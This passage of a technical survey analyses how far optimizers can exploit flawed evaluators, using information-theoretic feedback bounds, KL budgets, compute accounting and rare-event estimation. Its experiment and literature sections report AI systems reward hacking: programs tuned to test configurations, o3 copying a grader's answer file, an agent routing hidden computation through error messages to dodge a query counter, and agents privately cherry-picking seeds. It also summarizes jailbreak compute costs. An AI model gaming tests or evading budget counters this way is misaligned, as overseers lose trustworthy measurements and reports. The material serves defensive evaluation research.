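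Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a short argument that turns k into a limit on the searcher's success. With k bits there are at most 2^k possible records of the feedback. Each record, together with the searcher's own random choices, determines one final answer. If the challenger has placed the flaw at random, any answer chosen without feedback triggers it with probability p. The probability that the searcher's answer triggers it is therefore at most

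2^k · p.

In the twenty-feature example, ten bits of feedback allow a failure probability of at most 0.1%, while twenty bits may be enough to make failure certain. The formula has the same form as the limit under max divergence, where each bit of feedback counts as ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It also covers best-of-n sampling, where the scores affect only which of the n draws the method returns. Recording that choice takes log₂ n bits, so the formula gives 2^(log₂ n)·p, which is the familiar n·p.

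Capacity can greatly overstate what a searcher learns. When the score changes only for a complete match, each response has a capacity of 1 bit, but the answer is almost certain to be "no" and conveys about 0.00002 bits on average. Counting the possible records of responses gives a better limit. A searcher that stops at the first "yes" can produce only q + 1 different records in q queries, so its chance of success is at most (q + 1)/2^20. In the twenty-feature security game, the chance of success is exactly this limit.

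Limiting the average information conveyed, instead of the capacity, gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. This average is called mutual information and is a KL divergence. Dwork and colleagues note that k bits of mutual information can allow an event with base probability p to occur with probability k/(2·log₂(1/p)). For the twenty-feature flaw, one bit of mutual information can allow a probability of 2.5%, whereas one bit of capacity allows about two in a million. They therefore define max-information, which limits the largest probability ratio instead of the average log ratio. Max-information also adds up when an analyst runs several procedures in sequence, so an operator can treat it as a budget.

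*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) likewise expresses the number of queries needed to attack a language model in terms of the information each response leaks.

### Overfitting to a finite set of tests

The twenty-feature flaw is present every time the evaluator runs. Another kind of error arises because an evaluator tests each program on a limited number of cases, so a search can find programs that do well on those cases but no better on others. Adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, grew out of concern about scientists who reuse the same data, choosing each analysis after seeing the results of the last.

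Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explain why adaptivity matters when counting queries. If an analyst fixes m questions in advance, the amount of data required to estimate all m averages accurately from one dataset grows only with the logarithm of m. If later questions may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the data, the amount required can grow in proportion to m. With enough answers, an analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset and then ask a question on which the data are unrepresentative.

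Gallego applies this theory to programs that a language model improves against a test harness. The operator draws N test instances at random from the distribution of interest. A program's true score is its average over that distribution, its measured score is its average over the N instances, and all scores lie in a range of width B. The searcher submits programs one after another, and each may depend on all the earlier feedback. If the feedback has a total capacity of k bits, then with probability at least 1 − β no submitted program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

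r = B·√( ((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

This holds for any searcher, however capable and whatever it is trying to do. The proof has five steps:

1. Fix the searcher's private random choices. They are independent of the test instances, so the instances are still random draws.
2. Build a tree of everything that could happen. The root is the first program. Each possible response leads to a new node, which is the program that the searcher would submit next. Ten rounds with yes/no responses give 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 nodes. In general there are at most 2^k, so with the starting program the tree covers at most 2^(k+1) programs.
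3. Take any one program in the tree. The searcher's rule determined it before the operator drew the instances. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, therefore applies. The probability that the program's measured score is too high by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
4. Choose r so that this probability equals β/2^(k+1), which gives the formula above. The probability that any program in the tree is overrated by more than r is then at most β.
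5. The actual search follows one path through the tree, so the limit covers every program it submits.

The tree doesn't depend on the data, which affect only the path the search takes through it, so the argument needs no assumption about the searcher's strategy. Gallego checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

### How much data the guarantee needs

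Gallego's searches ran for ten rounds or more, with three test configurations per task. Even if the harness had returned only one bit per round, ten rounds with N = 3 and β = 0.05 would give an error bound of r = 1.33B, which guarantees nothing because no score can be wrong by more than B. The harness actually returned three 64-bit measurements per round, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which raises r to 14.9B.

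Certifying the measured score to within 0.1B would take about 530 test instances if each round returns one bit, and about 67,000 if it returns the full measurements. At this precision, each additional bit of feedback requires about 35 more instances. The guarantee becomes vacuous, whatever the size of the pool, once the feedback reaches about three bits per instance.

Most of the difficulty in the ten-bit example comes from the tiny pool. Even for a single program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with three instances gives an error of up to 0.71B. Testing on fresh data also requires far fewer instances than reusing data. An operator who tests only the final program, on instances not used in the search, needs about 150 of them for the same 0.1B error at 95% confidence, no matter how much feedback the search received.

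The limit holds only if the test instances are random draws and the searcher has no information about them beyond the counted feedback. Gallego's three configurations were a fixed set, so they don't meet the first condition. A language model that has seen the test cases in its training data, or reads about them in the task description, can submit a program tuned to them in the first round, with k = 0. The limit also doesn't cover flaws that affect every instance, such as the twenty-feature one.

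### Ways to give less feedback

Gallego describes the upper bound as a special case of standard arguments and credits several earlier papers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) used the same tree argument for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of η, only if the score beats the participant's previous best by a margin η. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

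On a scale from 0 to 1, a score can improve by η only about 1/η times. A list of when the improvements occurred and the new scores describes all the feedback. Blum and Hardt show that (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits are enough for t submissions. With η = 0.1, this is 183 bits for a thousand submissions and 303 bits for a million, although the danger would appear a thousand times greater if measured by query count alone.

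In a simulated attack, the scores on a conventional leaderboard soon became inaccurate, while those on the new one had only a small bias. In a rerun of a real competition from Kaggle, which hosts such contests, the conventional leaderboard's errors were mostly within ordinary sampling variation. But Dwork and colleagues (2014) report that Kaggle competitions frequently show significant overfitting. The worst-case bounds therefore don't predict how much a typical participant will overfit, and they are most useful when nobody can vouch for the searcher.

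Another approach is to add noise. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues describes a reusable holdout, a reserved dataset that analysts can consult only through an algorithm. If a result on the analyst's own data is close to the result on the reserved data, the algorithm only confirms it. Otherwise, the algorithm returns a value with random noise added. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the reserved dataset, as long as the number of overfit results grows no faster than the square of that size.

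Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove that without such a restriction, no efficient evaluator with n data points can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Here the assumption limits the computing power of the evaluator, whereas in an ordinary security proof it limits that of the attacker. For data with very many dimensions, they prove a similar limit even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power.

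Limiting average information is also useful for ordinary overfitting. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, show that the average overstatement of a selected result is at most

σ·√(2I/N),

where σ measures the spread of a single observation and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the noise in the results and the choice of which one to report. For scores in a range of width B, σ is at most B/2. Since k feedback bits carry at most k·ln 2 nats, the average overstatement is at most B·√(k·ln 2/(2N)), which is Gallego's formula without the terms for confidence.

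Russo and Zou's measure, the mutual information I, can give a lower figure when the searcher makes little use of the feedback. Picking the best of m independent, normally distributed results uses ln m nats, while picking at random from the best m₀ uses only ln(m/m₀). Sampling from the top fraction, as a quantilizer does, therefore also reduces overfitting. But I depends on how the searcher behaves, which an operator usually doesn't know. The capacity k depends only on the harness, so the operator can calculate it in advance.

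### The matching lower bound

Could a better proof make the limit much smaller? Gallego shows that it could not in general, under what he calls a richness assumption. Programs must be able to recognize which of m equally likely groups a test instance belongs to, and to score higher or lower by an amount σ depending on the group. (This σ is the size of a deliberate shift, not the spread in Russo and Zou's formula.) If m is at most N/4, there is then a strategy that uses m/2 bits of feedback and produces a program whose true score is no better than before, but whose measured score is higher by an average of at least

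(σ/8)·√(m/N).

Any valid guarantee must therefore allow for an error proportional to σ·√(k/N), which matches the upper bound except for constant factors.

With 48 test instances, 12 groups and σ = B/2, six bits of feedback are enough to raise the measured score by an average of at least 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation, the average rise was about 14 points. The upper bound for the same case is 29 points at 95% confidence, only about twice that average.

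The richness assumption is realistic for programs that receive each test's parameters at runtime, because they can read those parameters and adapt to them. Gallego also proves a partial converse, which is that if the parameters come from a very large set in which no single value is likely, a program that recognizes a limited number of individual values gains little from doing so. This result gives no protection against programs that exploit broader properties, such as a range of sizes or the statistical distribution of the data.

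### An experiment without an attacker

Gallego's experiment produced 53 winning programs from 65 search runs on 22 tasks. The prompt described how the harness computed the score but contained no instruction to game the tests. Sixteen of the wins (30%) failed to transfer to the held-out configuration, and an audit sorted these failures by cause. The audit also identified four suspicious programs that had passed the final test.

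| Audit grade | Programs | Cause | Example: speed relative to the starting program, measured and then held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Code tuned to the measured configurations and slow on others | 2.95, then 0.23 |
| B | 2 | Wrong results from code that the search had never run | 36.5, then incorrect |
| C | 4, counted as transfers | Special code for a held-out configuration that the task description had revealed | 3.92, then 4.08 |
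| D | 3 | A method that depended on the statistics of the measured data | 6.87, then 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 1.40, then 1.01 |

Excluding the two benign cases leaves 14 failures, or 26% of the wins. Adding the four grade C programs gives 18, or 34%. Ten of the 14 failures were mild. In these, the final program ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration, so the improvement had disappeared. Two other programs ran at about a third of the original speed or less, and two gave incorrect results.

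Some of these programs contained no visible sign of special treatment. In one grade A case, Opus 4.7's rewrite of a shared subroutine worked well when the program used it three times per thread. The held-out configuration used it fifteen times, which exhausted the processor's fast storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. The model never mentioned that configuration in ten rounds of recorded reasoning, and a search for suspicious branches in the code would have missed this program.

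To test the effect of the leaked descriptions, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once without the details of the held-out configuration. Four of the nine programs written from the original descriptions contained special code that matched the leaked details. None of those four model-task pairs produced such code when he removed the details. For GPT-5.5 on one task, the held-out result fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times. But the overall pass rate hardly changed, with seven of nine programs passing with the leak and eight of nine without it.

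These results are only weak evidence that feedback bits measure how much gaming to expect. The theorem treats feedback as the only source of information about the tests, but the harness also labeled each measured configuration with its parameters, and models sometimes guessed standard values from public knowledge. The experiment did not vary the amount of feedback alone, so it doesn't show whether fewer bits would have led to fewer failures.

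The 30% rate is also uncertain. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several wins came from the same tasks. Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches. One reproduced a benign result almost exactly, another produced nearly the same loss on the held-out configuration through different code, and the third no longer improved the measured score.

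Claude Fable 5, a language model, assigned the audit grades, and the author reviewed them. The auditor belongs to the same model family as Opus 4.7, one of the models under audit, but it had to cite specific code or measurements for each grade. A second model-based grader, which did not see the original grades, matched them in 15 of 21 cases, and in 18 of 21 on just whether a program had gamed the test. The hardest distinction was between grade D and benign.

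### Does adaptive search help in practice?

In the twenty-feature example, adaptivity can reduce the search from a million candidates to twenty. It seems to help less in real searches with language models. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyzed logs of evolutionary searches, in which a model revises its earlier candidates according to their scores, and found that independent sampling could often match their results with a fraction of the tokens. A language model can generate good candidates without feedback, and revising old ones requires longer prompts.

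*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied models that write software tests and improve them in response to feedback. When the researchers judged the tests against a single reference program, they overestimated the improvement by 9.46 to 14.85 percentage points, because some tests suited that program without being correct in general. They also compared real feedback with a placebo that kept the same prompts and amount of history but scrambled which inputs exposed which faults. The researchers consider it unresolved whether the detailed feedback helped.

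Both results suggest that a query count is a poor estimate of a particular searcher's strength. A thousand queries could come from a model that learns from every response or from one that would have found the same programs by sampling independently. Neither result justifies relaxing a limit on feedback, however, since a searcher that wastes its feedback today may use it better after an upgrade.

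## Computation: the cost that the other measures leave out

Two searchers can reach the same KL divergence, or use the same number of samples or queries, with very different amounts of computation. Suppose an answer can exploit the flaw in the test suite only if it contains one particular string of 128 random bits. A base policy that writes such bits at random produces the string with probability 2^-128, and a policy that always writes it is 128·ln 2 = 88.7 nats from the base policy. A task of 10,000 steps at 0.01 nats per step accumulates 100 nats, so a budget on that scale allows the policy to exploit the flaw every time. A budget of 1 nat allows it to do so in 1.2% of answers.

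No feasible blind search would find the string. A searcher that tested a trillion strings per second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 800 million of finding it. If the operator published a hash of the string, an adversary with unlimited computing power could recover the string without any queries, but a real adversary might need up to 2^128 hash computations.

Now suppose the operator generated the string carelessly, with a program whose only input is the time of day in seconds. That program can produce at most 86,400 different strings. A searcher who knows the program can compute them all, compare their hashes with the published one and find the right string almost at once. The optimized policy is still 88.7 nats from the base policy, because KL divergence depends on how rare the string is in the base policy's output, not on how hard the string is to compute.

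### Pseudorandom outputs

A policy can also be extremely far from the base policy in KL divergence without being any more dangerous. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer, random-looking sequence. A test is a program that reads a sequence and outputs 0 or 1. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of security, which is that every polynomial-time test outputs 1 almost equally often on the generator's sequences and on truly random ones. The difference must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the seed length. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but cryptographers conjecture that they do and rely on them.

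A cryptographically secure generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so the KL divergence of its output from uniform is at least (1,000,000 − 128)·ln 2, or about 693,000 nats. Suppose a model writes 50,000 answers and uses these bits to set the twenty features of each. With truly random bits, the chance that at least one answer triggers the twenty-feature flaw is 4.7%, and with the generator it must be almost exactly the same. If it were noticeably higher, checking the features would be an efficient way to tell the generator's output from random bits, which its security rules out.

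Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence as the evidence an observer gains about which policy is acting. In this case, only an observer with unlimited computing power could collect that evidence, for example by trying all 2^128 seeds. A KL budget would forbid this harmless change, while a budget of 1 nat permits a policy that triggers the flaw in 9.5% of answers. But indistinguishability also has a drawback for the developer, because anyone who holds the seed can predict every bit, and a monitor without the seed can't tell that the bits are predictable.

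Researchers have built limits on computation into measures of information. Finzi and colleagues separate data into a part that looks random to an observer with limited computing power and a part from which that observer can learn structure. *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines "hardness in relative entropy" (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence), a property that every one-way function has. Both proposals describe data or problems, so neither directly supplies a budget for a searcher.

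### Precomputation and advice

A model that learned the twenty-feature flaw can produce it in one sample, with no new query and no more computation than an ordinary answer takes. The search for the flaw used the developer's computation earlier, during training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) shows this in an experiment where the prompt contained a loophole, a hint that gave away the answer. The researchers made the hint harder to use by replacing a number with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. Models took longer to learn the harder versions, but all reached a similar reward, close to the maximum.

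Cryptographers have the same problem with precomputation. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, point out that standard security definitions count the cost of running an attack and leave out the cost of finding it. Their example is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve on which the usual attack takes about 2^128 operations to recover a secret key. An attacker could instead prepare a table:

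1. Before seeing any key, follow a huge number of pseudorandom walks across the points of the curve, about 2^170 steps in total.
2. Store only the end points, about 2^86 of them.
3. Given someone's public key, start a new walk from a point that depends on it. If this walk meets one of the old ones, the two continue together to the same stored end point, which reveals the secret key.

The last step takes only about 2^86 operations and succeeds with considerable probability. By the standard definition, P-256 therefore has a security level of about 2^86 instead of 2^128. A similar method breaks a cipher with a K-bit key in about 2^(2K/3) operations, which is 2^85 for AES with a 128-bit key. Counting the size of the adversary's program in its running time doesn't solve the problem, because a table of 2^86 entries adds far less than 2^128.

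Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about, since 2^170 steps of preparation are much less feasible than the ordinary attack. The gap matters in practice for evaluators, because a training run can easily supply the roughly one million samples needed to find the twenty-feature flaw, and the trained model can then use the flaw any number of times.

They recommend two changes to the definitions. One measures cost as chip area multiplied by time, which counts the storage that large tables need and removes the benefit of precomputation for P-256. The other requires constructivity, so an attack no longer counts if there is no feasible way to find it. The first change would add little to the measured cost of a learned exploit, because the pattern of twenty features takes only 20 bits to store. The second wouldn't exclude the exploit either, since training is a feasible way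 to find it.

Another approach allows unlimited preparation but limits how much of the result the attacker can keep. In *Non-uniformity and Quantum Advice in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2022), an offline phase with unlimited time passes advice of bounded length to an efficient online phase. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) measures such an attacker by the length S of the advice in bits and the online time T, usually counted in queries.

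In the twenty-feature game, a searcher with S bits of advice and q yes/no queries wins with probability at most

2^S · (q + 1)/2^20.

As with feedback bits, each bit of advice at most doubles the chance of success, so one more bit can help about as much as doubling the number of queries. But a limit on S is of little use for language models, because a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters stores 112 billion bits, and even the 128-bit string would take up about a billionth of that.

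The usual defense against advice is salting. After the attacker has finished preparing, the honest party draws a random value, the salt, which affects how the system behaves. According to *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting* (2024), a large enough range of salts makes any game about as secure against attackers with advice as against those without. *An Operator-Norm Approach to Security with Quantum Advice* (2026) cites a known bound for inverting a salted one-way function. The bound contains a term proportional to ST/(KN), where K is the number of possible salts and N is the size of the function's domain, so doubling the number of salts halves that term.

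An operator can salt an evaluator by drawing new test cases after training, which makes memorized answers useless but doesn't remove a flaw that every version of the evaluator shares. The seed of a pseudorandom generator works like a salt because it is drawn after the test is designed. Finzi and colleagues' definition lets the test use an advice string, but that string can't contain a seed that hasn't been chosen yet.

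### Counting operations

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes measuring an adversary's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. It studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries. If one model complies at the first attempt and another at the tenth, the attack's success rate within ten queries is 100% for both, although the second took ten times as many queries. A query can also require far more computation in one attack than in another. The framework draws on the idea of a work factor in computer security, which is the amount of computation an adversary needs to break a system.

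A model with N parameters uses about 2·N·L operations to process L tokens, so an eight-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion to write 250 tokens. Computing gradients adds about twice as many operations as the forward computation. The total for an attack includes the operations used by the target model, any second model that writes the prompts, and the judge that classifies the answer as harmful or not.

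To plot a risk-compute curve, the researchers run an attack on many requests with a budget of up to ten queries each. For each budget, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and plot it against the average number of operations used so far. One summary metric is the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%, which is infinite if it never does. The other, average efficiency, is the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute.

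The next table shows how two of the attacks performed on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. The last column is in trillions of operations per request.

| Target model | Attack | Success within 10 queries | Compute for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment | gradient-based | 100% | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment | template-based | 100% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | gradient-based | 99% | 20.0 |
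| Qwen2.5 7B | gradient-based | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | template-based | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | template-based | 94% | 22.8 |

Both attacks always succeed against the unaligned Tulu model, but one needs 6.4 times as much computation as the other. The gradient-based attack needs twenty times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template-based attack needs only 2.8 times as much. More training did not always make a model harder to attack. The template-based attack needed 52.4 trillion operations against Tulu after supervised fine-tuning, but only 25.7 trillion after two further training stages. Within a single safety-trained model, the computation needed varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

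Prompts optimized on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked against Qwen3 8B on only 15% of requests, but an attacker can do nearly all the computation for this attack without querying the target.

There are two reasons to treat the absolute numbers with caution. By the paper's formula, an eight-billion-parameter judge that processes 1,800 tokens, the low end of the reported range, uses about 29 trillion operations. Several totals in the table are smaller than that, so it is unclear how the judge's computation was counted in the published figures. Also, the stated formula for average efficiency gives an average risk without units, but the results are in risk per trillion operations.

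A risk-compute curve describes only the attacks that someone tried, so unlike a security bound, it leaves open that an attack needing less compute may exist. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attacks that adapt to a defense. Their models are also small by current standards. The method could still apply to an evaluator, with the searching agent's operations on one axis and the rate of the failure event on the other.

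*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* makes a similar argument about searches that write programs. In 600 logged runs, each candidate from an evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolutionary search about six times the compute. At equal token counts, its advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and 23% to 28% in the other three. Tokens are easier to count than operations, but a token takes more compute to generate with a large model than with a small one.

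### Search within a cost budget

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes automated research as a search under a cost budget. The systems in question read earlier work, write code, run experiments and revise their ideas. A trajectory τ is the record of one run, including each action, the agent that took it and the result. Every action has a cost. A tool call costs the computation it triggers, a message costs its tokens and their processing, and adding an agent costs its setup. If κ(τ) is the sum of these costs and B the budget, the reachable trajectories are

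T_B = {τ : κ(τ) ≤ B and P(τ) > 0},

where P(τ) is the probability that the system produces τ. The system tries to return the result of the reachable trajectory with the highest proxy score.

Taken literally, the definition of T_B includes a run that writes the correct 128-bit string at the first attempt, since such a run takes little computation and has a tiny but nonzero probability. The definition has the gap that Bernstein and Lange identified, because it counts the computation needed to follow a trajectory but not to find it. Akhbari notes that real systems can only examine a sample of the trajectories. To limit the search, an operator would need to cap the total computation used for that sample.

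A larger budget can also make an evaluator less reliable, as a large n does in best-of-n sampling. Akhbari calls this the overfitting tax, and in an evolutionary search it depends on every candidate evaluated across all generations.

A budget has to cover computation wherever it happens. Akhbari cites research agents that privately ran a method with many random seeds and reported only the best result. *AlgoEvo* (2026) describes a similar loophole. If a budget counts only calls to the official evaluator, an agent could score candidates with its own script. *AlgoEvo* added a second counter and compared the totals with the number of candidates generated.

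*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports a case from a version of its experiment that had no separate analysis step. A model first checked whether the evaluator would return the text of an error message. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 rules on made-up data and returned their rankings in the error message of a failed evaluation. The program revealed no hidden test data, but a query counter would have recorded the whole simulation as one failed attempt.

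### Inference compute and exploitation

Best-of-n sampling provides the most direct evidence on how exploitation changes with inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) divides its datasets into those with and without reward hacking. Accuracy rose steadily with more draws on the datasets without reward hacking, but on those with it, stopping early gave better accuracy than using the full number of draws and took much less compute. The effect of extra compute therefore depends on whether the search can reach the evaluator's errors.

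The evidence on longer reasoning is less direct because it comes from internal activations, which can change even when visible behavior stays the same. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used a monitor to estimate the probability of hacking from the activations of models fine-tuned on different proportions of reward-hacking examples. For models trained with 5% or 10% hacking examples, the estimate was higher when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, though the size of the effect varied between model families. Models trained only on benign examples showed no such increase.

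Some exploits need very little compute. In the token-cost study, a program for scheduling database transactions scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. The search found this exploit so early that the ratio was the same whether the researchers compared the search and independent sampling at equal numbers of candidates or equal numbers of tokens. After they disqualified incomplete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

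An exploit can take less computation than honest work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. One task, extracting identifiers from a large log, takes about eight tool calls to solve honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the grader's answers and copied them in two calls. A limit on operations high enough to allow the honest solution would not have prevented this shortcut. Across 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and they rose when agents had to complete longer chains of tasks.

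A model's capability matters as well as the amount of compute. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that more capable models produced more programs that exploited the scoring function. In the same experiments, using tokens to reason more deeply about fewer candidates worked better than using them to generate many. One system passed a conventional evolutionary search's final score after about 5 million tokens, an eighth of that search's budget.

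### Knowledge and access

Counting only the operations a model performs when it is used leaves out what it learned beforehand. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a weak verifier was wrong when it gave a model credit that it had previously withheld. This error rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, with similar results for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models' later answers exploited the verifier more, though generating them need not have taken more computation.

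*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models had learned to represent their evaluator, for example by predicting what it would accept. In its environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that measurably had this ability. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher on this ability than base versions in all three model families, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training could still partly suppress the hacking itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes experiments in which exploits learned on easier tasks carried over to new tasks and evaluators, sometimes without further training.

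Counting the computation used in training would overstate the effort, because most of it had nothing to do with the flaw, but leaving it out makes a learned exploit look as if it took no effort. An operator could instead test how often the model triggers known flaws before any search begins, though this wouldn't cover flaws the operator hasn't discovered.

Access to the evaluator's internals can also replace a long search. If the test suite's code is readable, a searcher can look up the twenty-feature pattern in one step. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports a comparable incident from its own development. An agent with tool access read the future availability of computers directly from the simulator's memory and scored far better than any legitimate solution. Two other search methods had missed this exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs.

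*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should not report a single rate that combines such manipulation of the test environment with exploitation of a learned reward model. The two also call for different defenses. In Thaman's benchmark, simple restrictions on the environment cut exploit rates by 87.7% without reducing task success. When the answer file was no longer visible, the same o3 agent solved the log task honestly.

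## Combining a budget with an estimate of how rare failures are

A budget limits how much more likely a failure can become, so the final risk also depends on the base failure probability p. Suppose an auditor checks 300 million independent answers from the base policy with a trusted test and finds no failures. The auditor can then be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100 million, because with a larger p, a check of that size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Best-of-1,000,000 makes a failure at most a million times as likely, so if p is below that bound, it fails in at most 1% of cases.

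A developer will often need to work backward from an acceptable failure rate to find how small p must be. The table does this for a limit of 1%. The last column gives the number of answers an auditor would have to check, without finding a failure, to be 95% confident that p is that small.

| Searcher allowed | Largest acceptable p | Failure-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy within a max divergence of 1 nat | 1 in 270 | 800 |
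| Best-of-6 | 1 in 600 | 1,800 |
| Any policy within an order-2 Rényi divergence of 1 nat | 1 in 27,000 | 82,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Any policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 1 in 6 million | 18 million |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Any policy within a KL divergence of 1 nat | 10^-46 | 10^46 |
| Any policy within a KL divergence of 10 nats | 10^-437 | 10^437 |

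For best-of-n, the acceptable p is about 0.01/n. For a KL budget of κ nats, the two-outcome inequality gives

ln(1/p) ≈ 100κ + 5.6,

so each additional nat requires p to be 43 orders of magnitude smaller. To meet the 1% limit under a budget of 1 nat, the flaw in the test suite would have to depend on 153 features instead of twenty.

Best-of-1,000,000 can be as far as 12.8 nats from the base policy, well outside a 1-nat budget, yet the acceptable p is about 10^38 times as large as it is for that budget. If a developer knew only that a policy was 12.8 nats from the base policy, the acceptable p would be 10^-559. If the developer also knew that the policy came from choosing among a million draws, the acceptable p would be 551 orders of magnitude larger.

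The KL requirement is so strict because it covers a policy that exploits the flaw in 1% of its answers without having to search for it. For rare failures, a developer who can count samples or cap the probability ratio should therefore do so rather than rely on a KL budget.

The same approach works for an adaptive searcher that receives k bits of feedback. The auditor runs the searcher with random bits in place of the real feedback and measures how often its final answer is a failure. Random bits match the real feedback with probability 2^-k, so the searcher fails at most 2^k times as often with real feedback. With ten bits, the failure rate under random feedback would have to be below about 1 in 100,000 to guarantee a rate below about 1 in 100 with real feedback.

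All these calculations require a test that recognizes failures more reliably than the evaluator does. Such a test might be too slow or expensive for training but practical for an audit. Even with such a test, plain sampling requires about 300 answers for each draw the searcher may make. Estimating smaller values of p requires other methods.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem as "low probability estimation" in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes/no property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

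The researchers tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model ranks a particular token first as the continuation. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get reference probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each method roughly 65,536 calls to the model. Plain sampling with that budget would almost always find no input that produces the target token.

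Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. In the twenty-feature example, suppose the auditor samples answers in which each feature matches with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2. All twenty then match in 12% of answers. Each such answer is about 127,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the base policy, so the auditor counts it as 1/127,000 of a failure. The expected average is 2^-20, and a thousand samples estimate it with a standard error of 9%.

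But the auditor has to know roughly where the failures are. Wu and Hilton find promising inputs with gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the target token's score. One method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens. Both are searches, so they depend on the same hints as an adaptive searcher. If the score doesn't change until all twenty features match, they are likely to find no failures and estimate p as zero.

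Their other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a failure. Splitting the twenty features into two groups of ten illustrates the idea. Among 65,536 ordinary answers, about 64 match the pattern in each group. If the groups are independent, probably none match in both, but the auditor can still multiply the two rates to get an estimate of 2^-20. If the second group always matches when the first does, the true probability is 2^-10, and that estimate is about a thousand times too low.

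Wu and Hilton apply this to a model's final activations, the numbers from which it computes its token scores. They split each activation into two uncorrelated components, then recombine the components from n samples to make n² artificial samples. A simpler method fits a curve based on the normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

They measured accuracy with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate e is

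p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
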